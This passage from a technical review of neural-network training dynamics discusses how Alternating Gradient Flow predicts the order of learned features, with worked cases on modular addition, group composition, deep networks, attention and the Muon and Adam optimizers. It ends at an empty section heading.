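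Boursier and Flammarion showed in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training Is a Two-Edged Sword* that early alignment can prevent a network from fitting the training data when the inputs are correlated. If one direction attracts neurons from every starting point, all neurons that could help gather there, and even an infinitely wide network stays at a positive loss. Dana and colleagues explain their result by noting that no such direction exists when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion found that the same alignment can instead lead the network to a solution that minimizes the error on new data, so failing to fit the training labels is not always harmful.

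The small norm of Theorem 3 does not carry over to correlated inputs in general either. Boursier and colleagues (2025) constructed data sets, in every dimension of three or more, with positively correlated inputs and labels that a single linear map fits exactly. On these data, gradient flow started from small weights with a tiny penalty on the norm ends at a function that one neuron can compute, however wide the network is. A network that uses two different directions would fit the same labels with a smaller norm.

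## Modular addition: predicting the order of Fourier features

On orthogonal inputs, a ReLU network memorizes groups of training points, and its random starting weights determine the groups. In modular addition, one rule covers every input: add two integers and take the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 12, 9 + 5 gives 2, as on a clock. Trained networks solve this task with Fourier features, meaning that each neuron's weights form a wave of a single frequency. Kunin and colleagues used AGF to predict the order in which these frequencies appear during training.

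### Addition as a sum of angles

The vector a·x represents the integer a. It is the template x, a fixed list of p numbers with mean zero, shifted cyclically by a places. With p = 5 and x = (4, 1, 0, −2, −3), the integer 1 becomes (−3, 4, 1, 0, −2) and the integer 2 becomes (−2, −3, 4, 1, 0). The network receives a·x and b·x and has to output (a + b)·x.

The training set contains all p² pairs, so the analysis doesn't address grokking, the phenomenon that made this task popular. In grokking, a network memorizes its training pairs and only much later starts to get unseen pairs right.

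The discrete Fourier transform breaks the template into waves. For frequency k it is

x̂[k] = Σ x[c] e^(−2πikc/p), summed over the positions c = 0, …, p − 1.

Each x̂[k] is a complex number with an amplitude |x̂[k]| and a phase. For a cosine wave of height h and frequency k, the amplitude |x̂[k]| is hp/2. Frequencies k and p − k describe the same wave, so for odd p the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 describe the template completely.

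Shifting the template by a places leaves every amplitude unchanged and moves the phase at frequency k by 2πka/p. At each frequency, an integer is thus an angle, and adding two integers means adding two angles. A product of two waves does this, because

cos α cos β = ½cos(α + β) + ½cos(α − β).

A linear network can't multiply its inputs, and Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that no linear network can solve the task. Kunin and colleagues use a squared activation, which lets the network multiply them.

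### The utility in terms of frequencies

In this network, a neuron has two vectors of input weights, u and v, and a vector of output weights w. It computes

f(a·x, b·x) = (⟨u, a·x⟩ + ⟨v, b·x⟩)² w.

Its output is a product of three weights, so κ = 3.

The square expands into ⟨u, a·x⟩², ⟨v, b·x⟩² and the cross term 2⟨u, a·x⟩⟨v, b·x⟩. The first of these doesn't depend on b, and if a is fixed, the average of the target over all b is zero, because all the shifts of a template with mean zero add up to zero. The first term therefore contributes nothing to the utility, and neither does the second. At the start of training this leaves

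U = (2/p²) Σ ⟨u, a·x⟩⟨v, b·x⟩⟨w, (a + b)·x⟩, summed over all pairs (a, b).

As the shift varies, each dot product traces out a sum of waves, and the wave at frequency k has a height proportional to |x̂[k]| times the amplitude of the weights at that frequency. The sum over a and b removes every combination except those in which all three waves have the same frequency. For odd p the result is

U = (4/p³) Σ |x̂[k]|³ |û[k]| |v̂[k]| |ŵ[k]| cos φ[k], summed over k = 1, …, (p − 1)/2,

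where φ[k] is the phase of u plus the phase of v, minus the phases of w and x. The cube appears because each of the three dot products contains the template once.

### How a dormant neuron aligns with a frequency

Theorem 5.1 of Kunin and colleagues describes the unit-norm weights with the highest utility. All three weight vectors are waves at the frequency with the largest amplitude in the template. They have equal norms, and their phases satisfy φ = 0. The maximal utility is

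U* = √(2/27) · |x̂[k]|³ / p^(3/2).

Doubling the amplitude of a frequency therefore makes its maximal utility eight times as large.

The theorem also states that the utility has no other local maxima, so that almost every dormant neuron would turn towards the strongest frequency. This appears to be wrong. Suppose a neuron's weights all lie at a weaker frequency, and a small amount ε of each weight vector is moved to the strongest frequency. The weaker frequency's contribution falls by an amount of order ε², while the strongest frequency adds only an amount of order ε³, because its term multiplies three small numbers. The utility therefore falls, so there is a local maximum at every frequency in the template. The linear attention model avoids this problem because its components all share the weight V, so the gain is also of order ε². Marchetti and colleagues prove a version of the theorem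 that describes only the global maximum.

The order of learning can still be derived, because the utility is a sum over frequencies. As long as a neuron is dormant, the part of its weights at one frequency grows independently of the parts at the others. If the part at frequency k has size m in each of u, v and w, and the phases match, then

dm/dt = √2 · |x̂[k]|³ m² / p^(3/2).

The quantity 1/m falls at a constant rate proportional to the cube of the amplitude, so a component at a frequency with half the amplitude of another must start more than eight times as large to reach order one first. Some neurons may start this way and align with the weaker frequency, but this rarely changes the order in which the network learns the frequencies. The order changes only if the largest initial component at the weaker frequency, across all neurons, is more than eight times the largest at the stronger one.

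The same equation gives the waiting time. If μ is the largest norm of any neuron at the start, the jump for frequency k comes at ordinary time

√3 · p^(3/2) / (√2 · |x̂[k]|³ μ)

or later. A random neuron has 3p weights, and only six dimensions of this weight space belong to any one frequency. For p = 20 that is six dimensions out of 60, so a typical neuron has about a third of its norm at a given frequency and needs at least three times as long as the bound. Mismatched phases delay it further, since alignment is not instantaneous when κ = 3.

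### Six neurons for each frequency

When an aligned neuron becomes active, its square produces more than the wave it needs:

(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½cos 2α + ½cos 2β + cos(α − β) + cos(α + β).

Only the last term depends on the sum of the two integers. A single neuron can't remove the other terms, but several neurons with different phases can together cancel them.

Kunin and colleagues therefore assume that a group of N neurons, all aligned with the same frequency, activates at once. By Theorem 5.2, such a group can lower the loss by at most |x̂[k]|²/p, and six neurons are enough to reach this limit. In their construction, the sum of the phases of u and v goes from 0° to 300° in steps of 60° across the six neurons, while their difference alternates between 0° and 180°. The phase of w follows from φ = 0. All unwanted terms then cancel. With four neurons arranged in the same way, the terms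 in 2α and 2β would remain.

At the minimum, the group computes exactly the wave of frequency k in the correct output. This removes the wave from the residual and the term for k from the utility, which otherwise keeps its form. Neurons at different frequencies have perpendicular output weights, so a new group doesn't disturb the earlier ones. With six neurons for each of about p/2 frequencies, a network of width 3p can learn any template.

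The assumption that neurons activate as a group matters more than the term "technical simplification" suggests. The formula for the loss implies that one neuron, restricted to its frequency, can remove at most a ninth as much loss as six can, because its unwanted terms add too much back. After one activation, eight ninths of the wave would remain in the residual. Strictly applied, AGF would thus predict several smaller drops for each frequency, and the loss would reach the level in Theorem 5.2 only once enough neurons had activated. The spacing of these drops depends on how similar the initial weights are.

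Kunin and colleagues also state a proof that the neurons stay at their frequency while the loss drops, but the calculation seems to overlook the case where the template contains frequency 3k. An unwanted term cos 2α multiplied by the neuron's own wave cos α contains cos 3α, so the gradient can then push the input weights towards 3k. This push ends once the group has cancelled its unwanted terms. In the follow-up paper, Marchetti and colleagues assume that neurons stay aligned, and they show that only the unwanted terms can cause a neuron to drift. They also measured the share of each neuron's weights at its dominant frequency during training. With smaller initial weights, the neurons concentrated more on one frequency and stayed there more reliably.

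### The experiment with p = 20

To test the predictions, Kunin and colleagues trained a network with 18 neurons on a template of three cosine waves, at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The amplitudes were 10, 5 and 2.5, which for p = 20 correspond to waves of height 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The theory predicts the values below, where the times are lower bounds in ordinary time for a largest starting norm of 0.001, chosen here for illustration.

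| Frequency | Amplitude | Maximal utility | Earliest jump time | Loss drop | Loss after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.04 | 110 | 5.00 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 876 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.048 | 7,010 | 0.31 | 0 |

The loss starts at 6.56. Each amplitude is half the previous one, so each drop in loss is a quarter of the previous drop, and the earliest jump time grows eightfold. The last feature accounts for about 5% of the initial loss but takes at least 64 times as long as the first.

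In training, the network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, 1, 3 and 5. Kunin and colleagues tracked the power of each frequency in the network's output, and it closely matched a numerical run of AGF started from the same weights. By the end of training, the output weights had separated into groups by frequency, with different phases within each group, as Theorem 5.2 requires. The template contains both frequency 1 and frequency 3, so the neurons at frequency 1 could have drifted, but the groups still formed.

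This experiment is good evidence for the order and the loss levels, but its design made the steps easy to see. The amplitudes differ by factors of two, and there are 18 neurons, exactly six for each of the three frequencies. The close agreement in timing comes from the numerical run, which used the actual starting weights, not from the formula. The abstract describes the result as "the first complete characterization of the training dynamics", but no theorem shows that gradient flow converges to AGF for this network.

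### One-hot encoding

Most studies of modular addition encode the integer a as a list of p numbers with a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere. The corresponding template is a single 1 with the mean subtracted, and all its nonzero frequencies have amplitude 1. For odd p, every frequency therefore has the same maximal utility and the same loss drop of 1/p. With p = 23, the loss would fall from 0.478 to zero in 11 equal steps of 0.043, but the data would not determine which frequency the network learns first.

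Which frequency wins depends instead on the starting weights. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron have matching phases and start at sizes m of 0.002 and 0.001. Their values of 1/m start at 500 and 1,000 and fall at the same rate. When the first frequency reaches size 1, the second has grown only to about 0.002, so the first frequency's advantage has increased from twofold to about 500-fold. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They prove that the frequencies within a neuron compete, and that the one with the largest starting magnitude and the smallest phase mismatch wins.

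Their network differs from the one in AGF by using the same input weights for both integers, and they train it with the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. In their main experiment they used p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, with PyTorch's default initial weights and the AdamW optimizer. After training, each neuron's weights followed a cosine of one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. The phase of the output weights was twice that of the input weights. This agrees with the condition φ = 0 in Theorem 5.1, because with one-hot encoding the template has phase zero, and shared input weights make the phases of u and v equal.

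Equal amplitudes also make the staircase less distinct. Neurons align with different frequencies from the beginning, so neurons at other frequencies can activate before a group of six forms for one frequency. Marchetti and colleagues report that features of similar strength tend to appear simultaneously. For their experiments, they constructed templates with well-separated amplitudes to obtain distinct plateaus, and they avoided very small amplitudes because the network may never learn them. The clean steps therefore depend on the templates, and we should not expect them with one-hot data.

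### Other explanations of Fourier features

In the earlier paper *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explained the solution at the end of training. In a classification task, the margin is the gap between the network's score for the correct answer and its highest score for a wrong one. They calculated that, for weights of limited size, the margin is largest only when each neuron is a wave of a single frequency. They measured size by adding up the cubes of the neurons' norms, which is unusual but suits quadratic neurons because their output also scales with the cube of the norm. When they trained a network of 2,000 quadratic neurons with a small penalty on this measure, the margin approached the theoretical maximum and the neurons were spread almost uniformly over the frequencies. The spread was similar for ReLU neurons.

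They also showed that the task can be solved without Fourier features. For any function of two integers modulo p, they constructed a network with 2p² neurons that computes it exactly and whose weights are spread over all frequencies. Training must therefore favour single frequencies. In their account this comes from the preference for a large margin, while in AGF it comes from the growth of dormant neurons near the origin. The accounts are compatible because margin maximization describes the end of training with a weight penalty, without predicting the order or timing of feature learning, while AGF describes the path of training without a penalty.

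Yuandong Tian proposed a third explanation in 2024. He and colleagues describe it as an analysis of a modified squared loss written in terms of frequencies, which covers data with more general algebraic structure than modular addition. It derives how the frequencies change during training only heuristically. Kunin and colleagues summarize Tian's explanation as combining the algebraic structure of the solution set with a bias towards simple solutions.

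Since all these theories predict Fourier features, finding them in a trained network is weak evidence for any one theory. The order in which the network learns the frequencies is a better test, but it requires a template with unequal amplitudes, so the one-hot data used in most earlier work can't distinguish AGF from the alternatives in this way.

### Other groups and longer sums

The integers modulo p form a group, a set of reversible operations in which any two combine to give another operation in the set. Another group, D₃, consists of the six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. The order of operations matters in D₃, because rotating the triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from doing the same reflection first.

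For a general group, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. Modular addition has one irreducible representation for each frequency, and its matrices are 1 × 1. D₃ has two irreducible representations of dimension 1, one of which is trivial, and one of dimension 2. The Fourier coefficient x̂[ρ] for a representation ρ is also a matrix.

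Marchetti and colleagues extended the AGF analysis to any finite group and to sequences of k elements, using a polynomial activation of degree k. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the maximum of the utility lies at the representation, among those not yet learned, with the highest value of

‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (Cn)^((k−1)/2).

Here ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix x̂[ρ] can stretch a vector, n is the dimension of the representation, and C is 1 if the representation is real and 2 otherwise. For modular addition with k = 2, the score reduces to the cube of the amplitude. Strong frequencies have a larger advantage in longer sums. Doubling the amplitude multiplies the score by 8 when adding two numbers and by 64 when adding five.

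The denominator favours representations of low dimension. With one-hot encoding, every x̂[ρ] has size 1 except the trivial one, which centring removes. In D₃, the nontrivial one-dimensional representation, which is 1 on rotations and −1 on reflections, has a score of 1 for every k. The two-dimensional representation scores 0.71 for k = 2 and 0.25 for k = 5. One-hot encoding therefore produces a definite order for D₃, but a tie for modular addition with odd p. For even p, all frequencies tie except p/2, whose score is √2 times as high when k = 2 because its representation is real.

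For D₃, the order by utility is the reverse of the order by loss drop. Learning the one-dimensional representation lowers the loss by 1/12 and learning the two-dimensional representation lowers it by 4/12, but the one-dimensional representation comes first. In modular addition with odd p, the two orders always agree because both the utility and the loss drop increase with the amplitude. Cases like D₃, where the two orders differ, help distinguish the activation order from other orderings, including the Bayesian one.

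Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on D₃ with one-hot encoding for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5. The sign representation appeared first, and the delay before the two-dimensional one increased with k. This increase may not be due to k alone, because they also raised the initialization scale from 2 × 10⁻⁷ at k = 2 to 2 × 10⁻³ at k = 5 and used a different learning rate for k = 2. The result still supports a 2023 conjecture by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda that networks learn representations from low to high dimension. It also explains why this order had been hard to detect, since earlier experiments used k = 2, where the bias toward low dimension is weakest.

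Adding more numbers requires a much wider network. The construction for modular addition uses (k + 1)2^(k−1) neurons for each frequency, which is 6 for two numbers, 16 for three and 224 for six. Part of this growth is unavoidable, because writing a product of k numbers as a sum of k-th powers takes at least 2^(k−1) terms. In 2,205 training runs with different group sizes, widths and sequence lengths, the width at which networks learned the task perfectly scaled roughly in line with this formula. Somewhat narrower networks often found good partial solutions, but their training was unstable. These runs used the optimizer Adam, so they test how wide a network must be but provide little evidence about the path of gradient flow.

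*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate proof that doesn't use AGF. It covers pairs of elements from any finite group, with one-hot encoding, squared activations and the cross-entropy loss, and analyses how the neurons' directions change while the network's outputs are still small. With probability 1 over the random starting weights, each neuron converges to a single irreducible representation, and its Fourier coefficients become rank-one matrices. In commutative groups, the neuron almost surely converges to the representation that dominates it at the start, and each nontrivial representation is equally likely to be that one. This alignment result is stronger than AGF's for one-hot data, but it doesn't give a sequence of loss levels.

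### ReLU and other activations

The AGF analysis covers only polynomial activations. Marchetti and colleagues argue that a smooth activation should behave similarly if its expansion around zero contains a term of degree k, since this term supplies the product of the k inputs. They tested this on modular addition with tanh, whose expansion has a cubic term but no quadratic one, and GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, whose expansion has a quadratic term but no cubic one. As expected, tanh networks learned in steps for k = 3 and GELU networks did so for k = 2. When the activations were swapped, the networks appeared to learn several frequencies at the same time.

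ReLU networks also learned the frequencies in an order similar to the polynomial networks. This argument doesn't explain why, because the ReLU has no such expansion at zero, where it has a kink. The ReLU's utility also has order κ = 2 instead of 3, so the cubic growth law and the waiting times above don't apply.

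## Deeper networks, other architectures and other optimizers

The derivation of AGF assumes a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds its own term to the output. In a deeper network, a neuron's effect on the output depends on which neurons are active in later layers. Researchers have proved parts of the AGF picture for deep networks and for convolutional and attention layers, usually for one stage of training at a time. The choice of optimizer matters more, since under some popular optimizers even a linear network may not learn its strongest mode first.

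### Utility in a deep network

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study fully connected networks of any depth with activations such as the linear function, the ReLU, and powers of either. For a network with weights u and a list z that contains one number for each training point, they define the neural correlation function

N(u) = z₁f(x₁; u) + z₂f(x₂; u) + … + zₙf(xₙ; u).

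z contains the labels at the origin and the residuals at a later saddle, so N is the utility summed over the data instead of averaged. N splits into the utilities of the individual neurons in a two-layer network, but it doesn't split at the origin in a deeper one. There, the output is zero unless a chain of nonzero weights runs through every layer, so all the layers have to grow together.

At a later saddle, some neurons in each layer are active, and a dormant neuron can send its signal through them. Kumar and Haupt expand the output in the small weights of the dormant neurons and keep the lowest-order part. This part has one term per dormant neuron, which multiplies three quantities:

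- the neuron's activation, computed from the active neurons in the layer below;
- its output weights;
- the sensitivity of the network's output to the inputs of the next layer.

Each term depends on only one neuron's weights, as in AGF. Neurons in the same layer share a utility function, so a network with L layers of weights has L − 1 utility functions, one for each hidden layer.

The order κ also differs between the origin and later saddles. If the activation is homogeneous of degree p, an L-layer network has order 1 + p + p² + … + p^(L−1) at the origin, which is 3 for a three-layer ReLU network and 7 for a three-layer quadratic one. Near a later saddle, a single dormant neuron has order p + 1 at any depth.

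### The first escape

In earlier work, Kumar and Haupt calculated how long a network stays near the origin. If all the starting weights together have norm α, the flow leaves at about

ln(1/α) / (2N*) for κ = 2,
1 / (κ(κ−2) N* α^(κ−2)) for κ > 2,

where N* is the value of N at the unit-norm direction to which the weights converge. These are AGF's jump times for small α, with the whole network in place of a single neuron.

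For example, in a linear network with one neuron per hidden layer and a target whose correlation with the input is 1, the best direction gives each of the L weights size 1/√L. This gives N* = L^(−L/2), where N is averaged over the data. The approximate escape times are as follows.

| Layers of weights | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 17 | 170 |
| 4 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 3,700,000 |

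Simulations of deep networks therefore can't use very small starting weights. In their comparisons, Kumar and Haupt used starting weights of norm 0.01 for three-layer networks and 0.1 for four-layer networks.

They also proved that after leaving the origin the flow comes arbitrarily close to a saddle, and that neurons whose weights became negligible during alignment stay negligible until the flow gets there. The result covers deep linear networks and activations such as the quadratic and the squared ReLU, but not the ReLU. It also assumes that the weights converge to a direction that has positive N and satisfies a second-order condition.

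*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the directions in which gradient descent can leave the origin. In the optimal direction, the largest singular value of the ℓ-th layer's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times every other. This lower bound is about 1.3 in layer 3 and reaches 2 only in layer 16, so the theorem guarantees a tendency toward low rank in deep layers but little in the first few. Kumar and Haupt found a much stronger effect in simulations of deep ReLU networks. Early in training, the weight matrices in every layer typically had rank one, so one neuron per layer could have produced the same output.

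Several features can still leave the origin together in a rank-one escape, as Rawal and DeWeese's theorem describes for networks with a single output.

Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that, after escaping the origin, gradient descent visits saddles of increasing bottleneck rank, which is roughly how narrow a layer can be while the network still represents the learned function. Their theorem covers only the escape.

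### Alignment near later saddles

Kumar and Haupt's main theorem concerns a network that starts very close to a saddle where some neurons have zero input and output weights. The active weights barely move for a time proportional to 1/α^(κ−2), where α is now the distance from the saddle. During that time, the dormant weights stay of size α or smaller, and either converge in direction to a critical point of the utility on the unit sphere or shrink towards zero. This proves AGF's utility maximization step at later saddles of a deep network.

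The first of the theorem's two assumptions is that the output is smooth enough for the expansion in small weights. Polynomial activations such as x and x² satisfy it, as do the fourth and higher powers of the ReLU, but the ReLU itself does not.

The second is that the active weights sit at a local minimum of their own loss that is not too flat. Near the minimum, the gradient norm must be at least a constant times the excess loss raised to some power below κ/(2(κ−1)), which is ¾ for κ = 3. A loss that grows like the square of the distance from the minimum has the power ½ and meets this condition, while one that grows like the fourth power has exactly ¾ and does not. The condition matters because quadratic neurons take a time of order 1/α to align, and the active weights could drift far in that time if the loss were too flat.

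The theorem covers alignment but not the escape that follows. For κ = 2, the guaranteed time doesn't grow as α shrinks, whereas the escape takes time of order ln(1/α). The theorem also takes the direction of the dormant weights as given. That direction can determine which way the flow leaves the saddle, and Kumar and Haupt have no result that gives this direction when the network arrives from an earlier saddle. AGF carries the directions over from the previous round, but only for two-layer networks.

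Kumar and Haupt studied the escape from the saddle by simulation, using three-layer networks with ten neurons in each hidden layer, one of them active. In a quadratic network, one more neuron in the first hidden layer stood out after 180,000 steps, while the loss had hardly changed. In a ReLU network, several first-layer neurons had grown after 6,000 steps, but their input weights were almost exactly proportional, so a single neuron could replace them. When training continued, the loss dropped and levelled off near another saddle, and the neurons that were dormant before the drop stayed dormant. Kumar and Haupt say they can't prove these observations.

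Sometimes the leading term of N is zero for every choice of dormant weights, which makes the theorem vacuous. This happens in deep matrix factorization. Suppose a three-layer linear network has learned the best map of rank one. A new neuron in one hidden layer has to share the existing path through the other hidden layer, so it can only reuse an input or output direction that the network has already fitted. Learning another mode requires a new neuron in each hidden layer at once, and the escape is again slow. In simulations of such cases, higher-order terms appeared to determine the direction of the weights.

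### Neuron Pursuit

Kumar and Haupt based a training algorithm, Neuron Pursuit, on this picture. It starts with one neuron in each hidden layer. It maximizes N from several random starting directions, keeps the best result, scales the weights down and runs gradient descent to convergence. Each later iteration computes the residual, searches every hidden layer for the neuron with the highest utility, adds that neuron with tiny weights and trains the whole network again.

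Unlike AGF, Neuron Pursuit chooses a layer as well as a direction. But it does not track accumulated utility, so it always adds the neuron that currently matches the residual best. It also gives no jump times.

This changes the outcome for diagonal linear networks. Kumar and Haupt show that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm is equivalent to orthogonal matching pursuit, the greedy method that Pesme and Flammarion had contrasted with gradient flow. Kumar and Haupt suspect that the random search directions cause the difference. That may be true for quadratic neurons, but in a diagonal network, alignment takes up a vanishing share of the plateau, and the growth carried over from earlier rounds is enough to explain the difference.

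The algorithm learns well on small problems. In one example, it recovered a function of three of 20 binary inputs from 500 samples in two iterations. A ReLU network with two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second can represent this function. Kumar and Haupt then compared the algorithm with gradient descent from small initial weights, on networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer and inputs of dimension 50.

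| Target | Hidden neurons in the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nested ReLU function on a sphere | 2 + 1 | Neuron Pursuit needs fewer samples |
| Sum of three such functions | 6 + 3 | Gradient descent does better |
| x₁x₂ − x₁x₂x₃x₄ on binary inputs | – | Neuron Pursuit does slightly better |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ on binary inputs | – | About equal |

Both methods needed more samples for the last target than for the preceding one. The last target is a parity, whose useful directions do not appear in the first gradient signal. For the third target, the experiment used a leaky ReLU with slope ½ for negative inputs, because with the ReLU the utility became zero partway through and the algorithm could not continue.

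They also trained a two-layer quadratic network on modular addition with p = 59, using 1,600 of the 3,481 pairs. After 35 iterations, it classified all the training pairs correctly and made few errors on the rest, and its weights were concentrated around single frequencies. Each iteration adds one neuron, so the network had about 35 by then. Fitting the output exactly with AGF's groups of six would take 174 neurons, but correct classification only requires the right answer to have the highest score. The encoding was one-hot, so this experiment doesn't test the order in which frequencies are learned.

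### Convolutional kernels and attention heads

Zhang and colleagues explain the steps through symmetries of the architecture instead of utility. They call a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head a unit, and prove that gradient flow preserves certain relations between units:

- Two units with equal weights stay equal.
- A unit with zero weights stays at zero, if zero input weights silence it for every input.
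- Two units with proportional weights stay proportional, if a unit's output scales in proportion to its input weights, as for a ReLU neuron.
- Linearly dependent units stay dependent, if each unit is linear in its input weights.

Each relation lets a narrower network compute the same function, so it lowers what Zhang and colleagues call the effective width. If a small push from a saddle breaks exactly one relation, the flow moves to a critical point whose effective width is one larger. A simpler function here is one that requires fewer units, which means a lower rank in a linear network, fewer kinks in a ReLU network, or fewer heads in an attention model.

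The relations hold for any data set and any smooth loss, but how the network comes near them is less certain. Zhang and colleagues prove their growth results for simplified equations near the origin, and they describe their argument for the path between saddles as heuristic. They conjecture the same behaviour for activations of degree higher than 2 as for quadratic ones, and a simulation with a cubic activation agrees.

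AGF's saddles use only the relation with zero weights, but for κ = 2 training often produces something else. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, ReLU networks settled with many neurons along one direction, and later along two. Neurons that share a direction together compute what one neuron could, so AGF still predicts the right function and loss.

AGF's prediction for tanh networks differs from that of Zhang and colleagues. Near zero a tanh neuron is almost linear, so many neurons turn the same way and grow together. But two tanh neurons with proportional weights of different sizes do not add up to one tanh neuron. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the network to miss the one-neuron saddle, whereas AGF activates only the neuron that reaches the threshold first. They conclude that tanh networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. When they used z·tanh(z) instead, which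 is quadratic near zero, the saddle-to-saddle steps appeared in simulation.

They also tested how width and data affect the plateaus. More neurons hardly changed the loss curve of a linear network, but more heads shortened the plateaus of a linear attention model, because the largest of many random heads starts closer in size to the next largest. Equal mode strengths removed every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model, because its heads still started at different sizes. AGF predicts the same results, because its thresholds stay spread out only for κ = 3.

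Some architectures do not learn in steps because one unit is enough. Zhang and colleagues mention linear networks with a single input or output, and linear attention in which the key and query weights are the same.

Ordinary softmax attention is a harder case. A softmax head with zero key and query weights still averages all positions equally, so its utility contains a term in the value weights alone and κ = 1. The head starts learning at once unless the target is uncorrelated with that average. AGF excludes such heads because it assumes that a dormant unit outputs zero.

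For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the order of a unit in its own weights still determines whether directions or units separate within a layer, and their simulations of several deep networks are consistent with this. They leave open which layer gains a unit at each step, a choice that Neuron Pursuit makes by comparing utilities. Networks with skip connections might also recruit whole layers. As indirect support, they cite work showing that large transformers can lose up to half of their deeper layers and keep their performance after a little further training.

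### Muon and Adam

Gradient flow learns strong features first because a small weight changes at a rate that depends on its own size and on the strength of its feature. Many optimizers change this relation. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies how much simplicity bias depends on the optimizer. Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, combines the gradient of a whole matrix with momentum and makes the singular values of the result approximately equal to 1 before each step.

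The two-mode linear network with strengths 2 and 1 illustrates the possible effect. If each mode has its own hidden direction and we ignore momentum, Muon makes a mode's two weights a and b grow at rate 1, instead of at their gradient flow rates, until ab reaches the mode's strength σ. The learned part of every mode is then about t², so a mode of strength σ is complete at time √σ.

The weaker mode therefore finishes first, at time 1, and the stronger one at 1.4. The loss falls from 2.5 to 1.8 at time 0.5, to 0.5 at time 1 and to zero at time 1.4. There is no plateau, however small the starting weights are. Gradient flow would have learned the stronger mode first and paused at a loss of 0.5.

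This is an idealized calculation, and nonlinear networks may behave differently. But Muon also hinders early alignment. When a layer has no more neurons than inputs, the updates of its neurons are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the neurons can't all align with the same direction at once.

Adam changes the growth law separately for each weight. It divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate per step even if its gradient is tiny. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that starts at 0.0001 can reach 0.1 in about 100 steps. If each mode of the linear example has its own weights, Adam gives approximately the same result as Muon. Momentum alone is less disruptive because the equations for κ = 2 stay linear near the origin, and stronger modes still grow faster.

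### Noise in the gradients and labels

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and the labels may contain errors. This noise can't move a neuron with zero weights, because such a neuron has zero gradient for every example and every label. More generally, the relations of Zhang and colleagues hold for any data set, so they also hold for each random batch. Noise affects a dormant neuron only in proportion to its small weights, so it does little to push the neuron away from zero and shorten the plateaus.

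Noise can keep a weak feature dormant. Suppose a linear neuron has equal weights a = w = m, a target correlation g and a learning rate η, and the labels have fresh random errors at every step. Each step multiplies m by 1 + η(g + ξ), where ξ is random with mean zero and variance v. On average, ln m grows by about ηg − ½η²v per step, so the neuron tends to shrink if g is below ½ηv. With η = 0.1 and v = 4, this threshold is 0.2, and a feature with g = 0.3 grows about a third as fast as it would without noise. If the noise is equally strong for all features, they are learned in the same order but further apart in time. If one feature's inputs are noisier than another's, the order can change.

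Zihan Wang and Arthur Jacot found that in deep linear networks with a penalty on the squared weights, stochastic gradient descent makes one-way jumps from high to low rank. Gradient flow from small initial weights instead increases the rank.

Label errors that stay the same throughout training add false features. Suppose a linear network has 100 whitened inputs and 100 outputs, and every label has an independent error of variance 1. With 10,000 samples, the errors add random modes of strength up to about 0.2 to the input-output correlation matrix. A true mode of strength 1 jumps at accelerated time 1, while the false modes start to appear only at about time 5. The steps keep their order, and stopping between these times would avoid fitting most of the noise. But a true mode of strength 0.1 would be indistinguishable from the false ones.

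### Why most loss curves look smooth

The loss of most real networks falls smoothly, which is the most obvious objection to this picture. Kunin and colleagues saw a smooth loss curve on CIFAR-10 and suggested that many activations might overlap. Yunwei Ren, Eshaan Nichani, Denny Wu and Jason Lee analysed a version of this idea in 2025, for a two-layer network that learns a sum of many neurons with perpendicular directions from Gaussian data. Stochastic gradient descent learns each direction abruptly, but if the sizes of the target neurons follow a power law, the many small drops add up to a smooth power-law loss curve.

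Even in a linear network, a loss that falls in jumps can approach a smooth curve. If the target has modes of strength 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the network learns them in jumps at accelerated times 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The first jump lowers the loss from 0.82 to 0.32, but the tenth lowers it only from 0.053 to 0.048. As the jumps shrink, the loss follows the curve 1/(2t) more and more closely, where t is accelerated time.

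At realistic starting weights, the drops also overlap. In ordinary time, successive drops are ln(1/α) apart, which is 9.2 for α = 0.0001, while the drop of mode k lasts about 2.2k, so from the fifth mode on, each drop lasts longer than the gap to the next. Separating the first 100 drops would require α below about 10⁻⁹⁶.

This answers the objection only in part, because a network in the lazy regime also produces a smooth curve. Zhang and colleagues found that the shape of the loss curve can mislead in other ways too. When they started linear networks from large low-rank weights with a small perturbation, the loss first fell exponentially, as in lazy training, and then went through plateaus and drops. When the starting rank was exactly the rank the target required, the loss fell exponentially without a plateau, although the network learned a low-rank solution. With random starting weights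 of intermediate size, the plateaus were faint, but the network still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

Telling these cases apart requires measuring the features themselves, such as the singular values of a linear network or the power at each frequency in modular addition. This is much harder on natural images, because nobody has a list of the features in advance.

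## The order a Bayesian posterior favours

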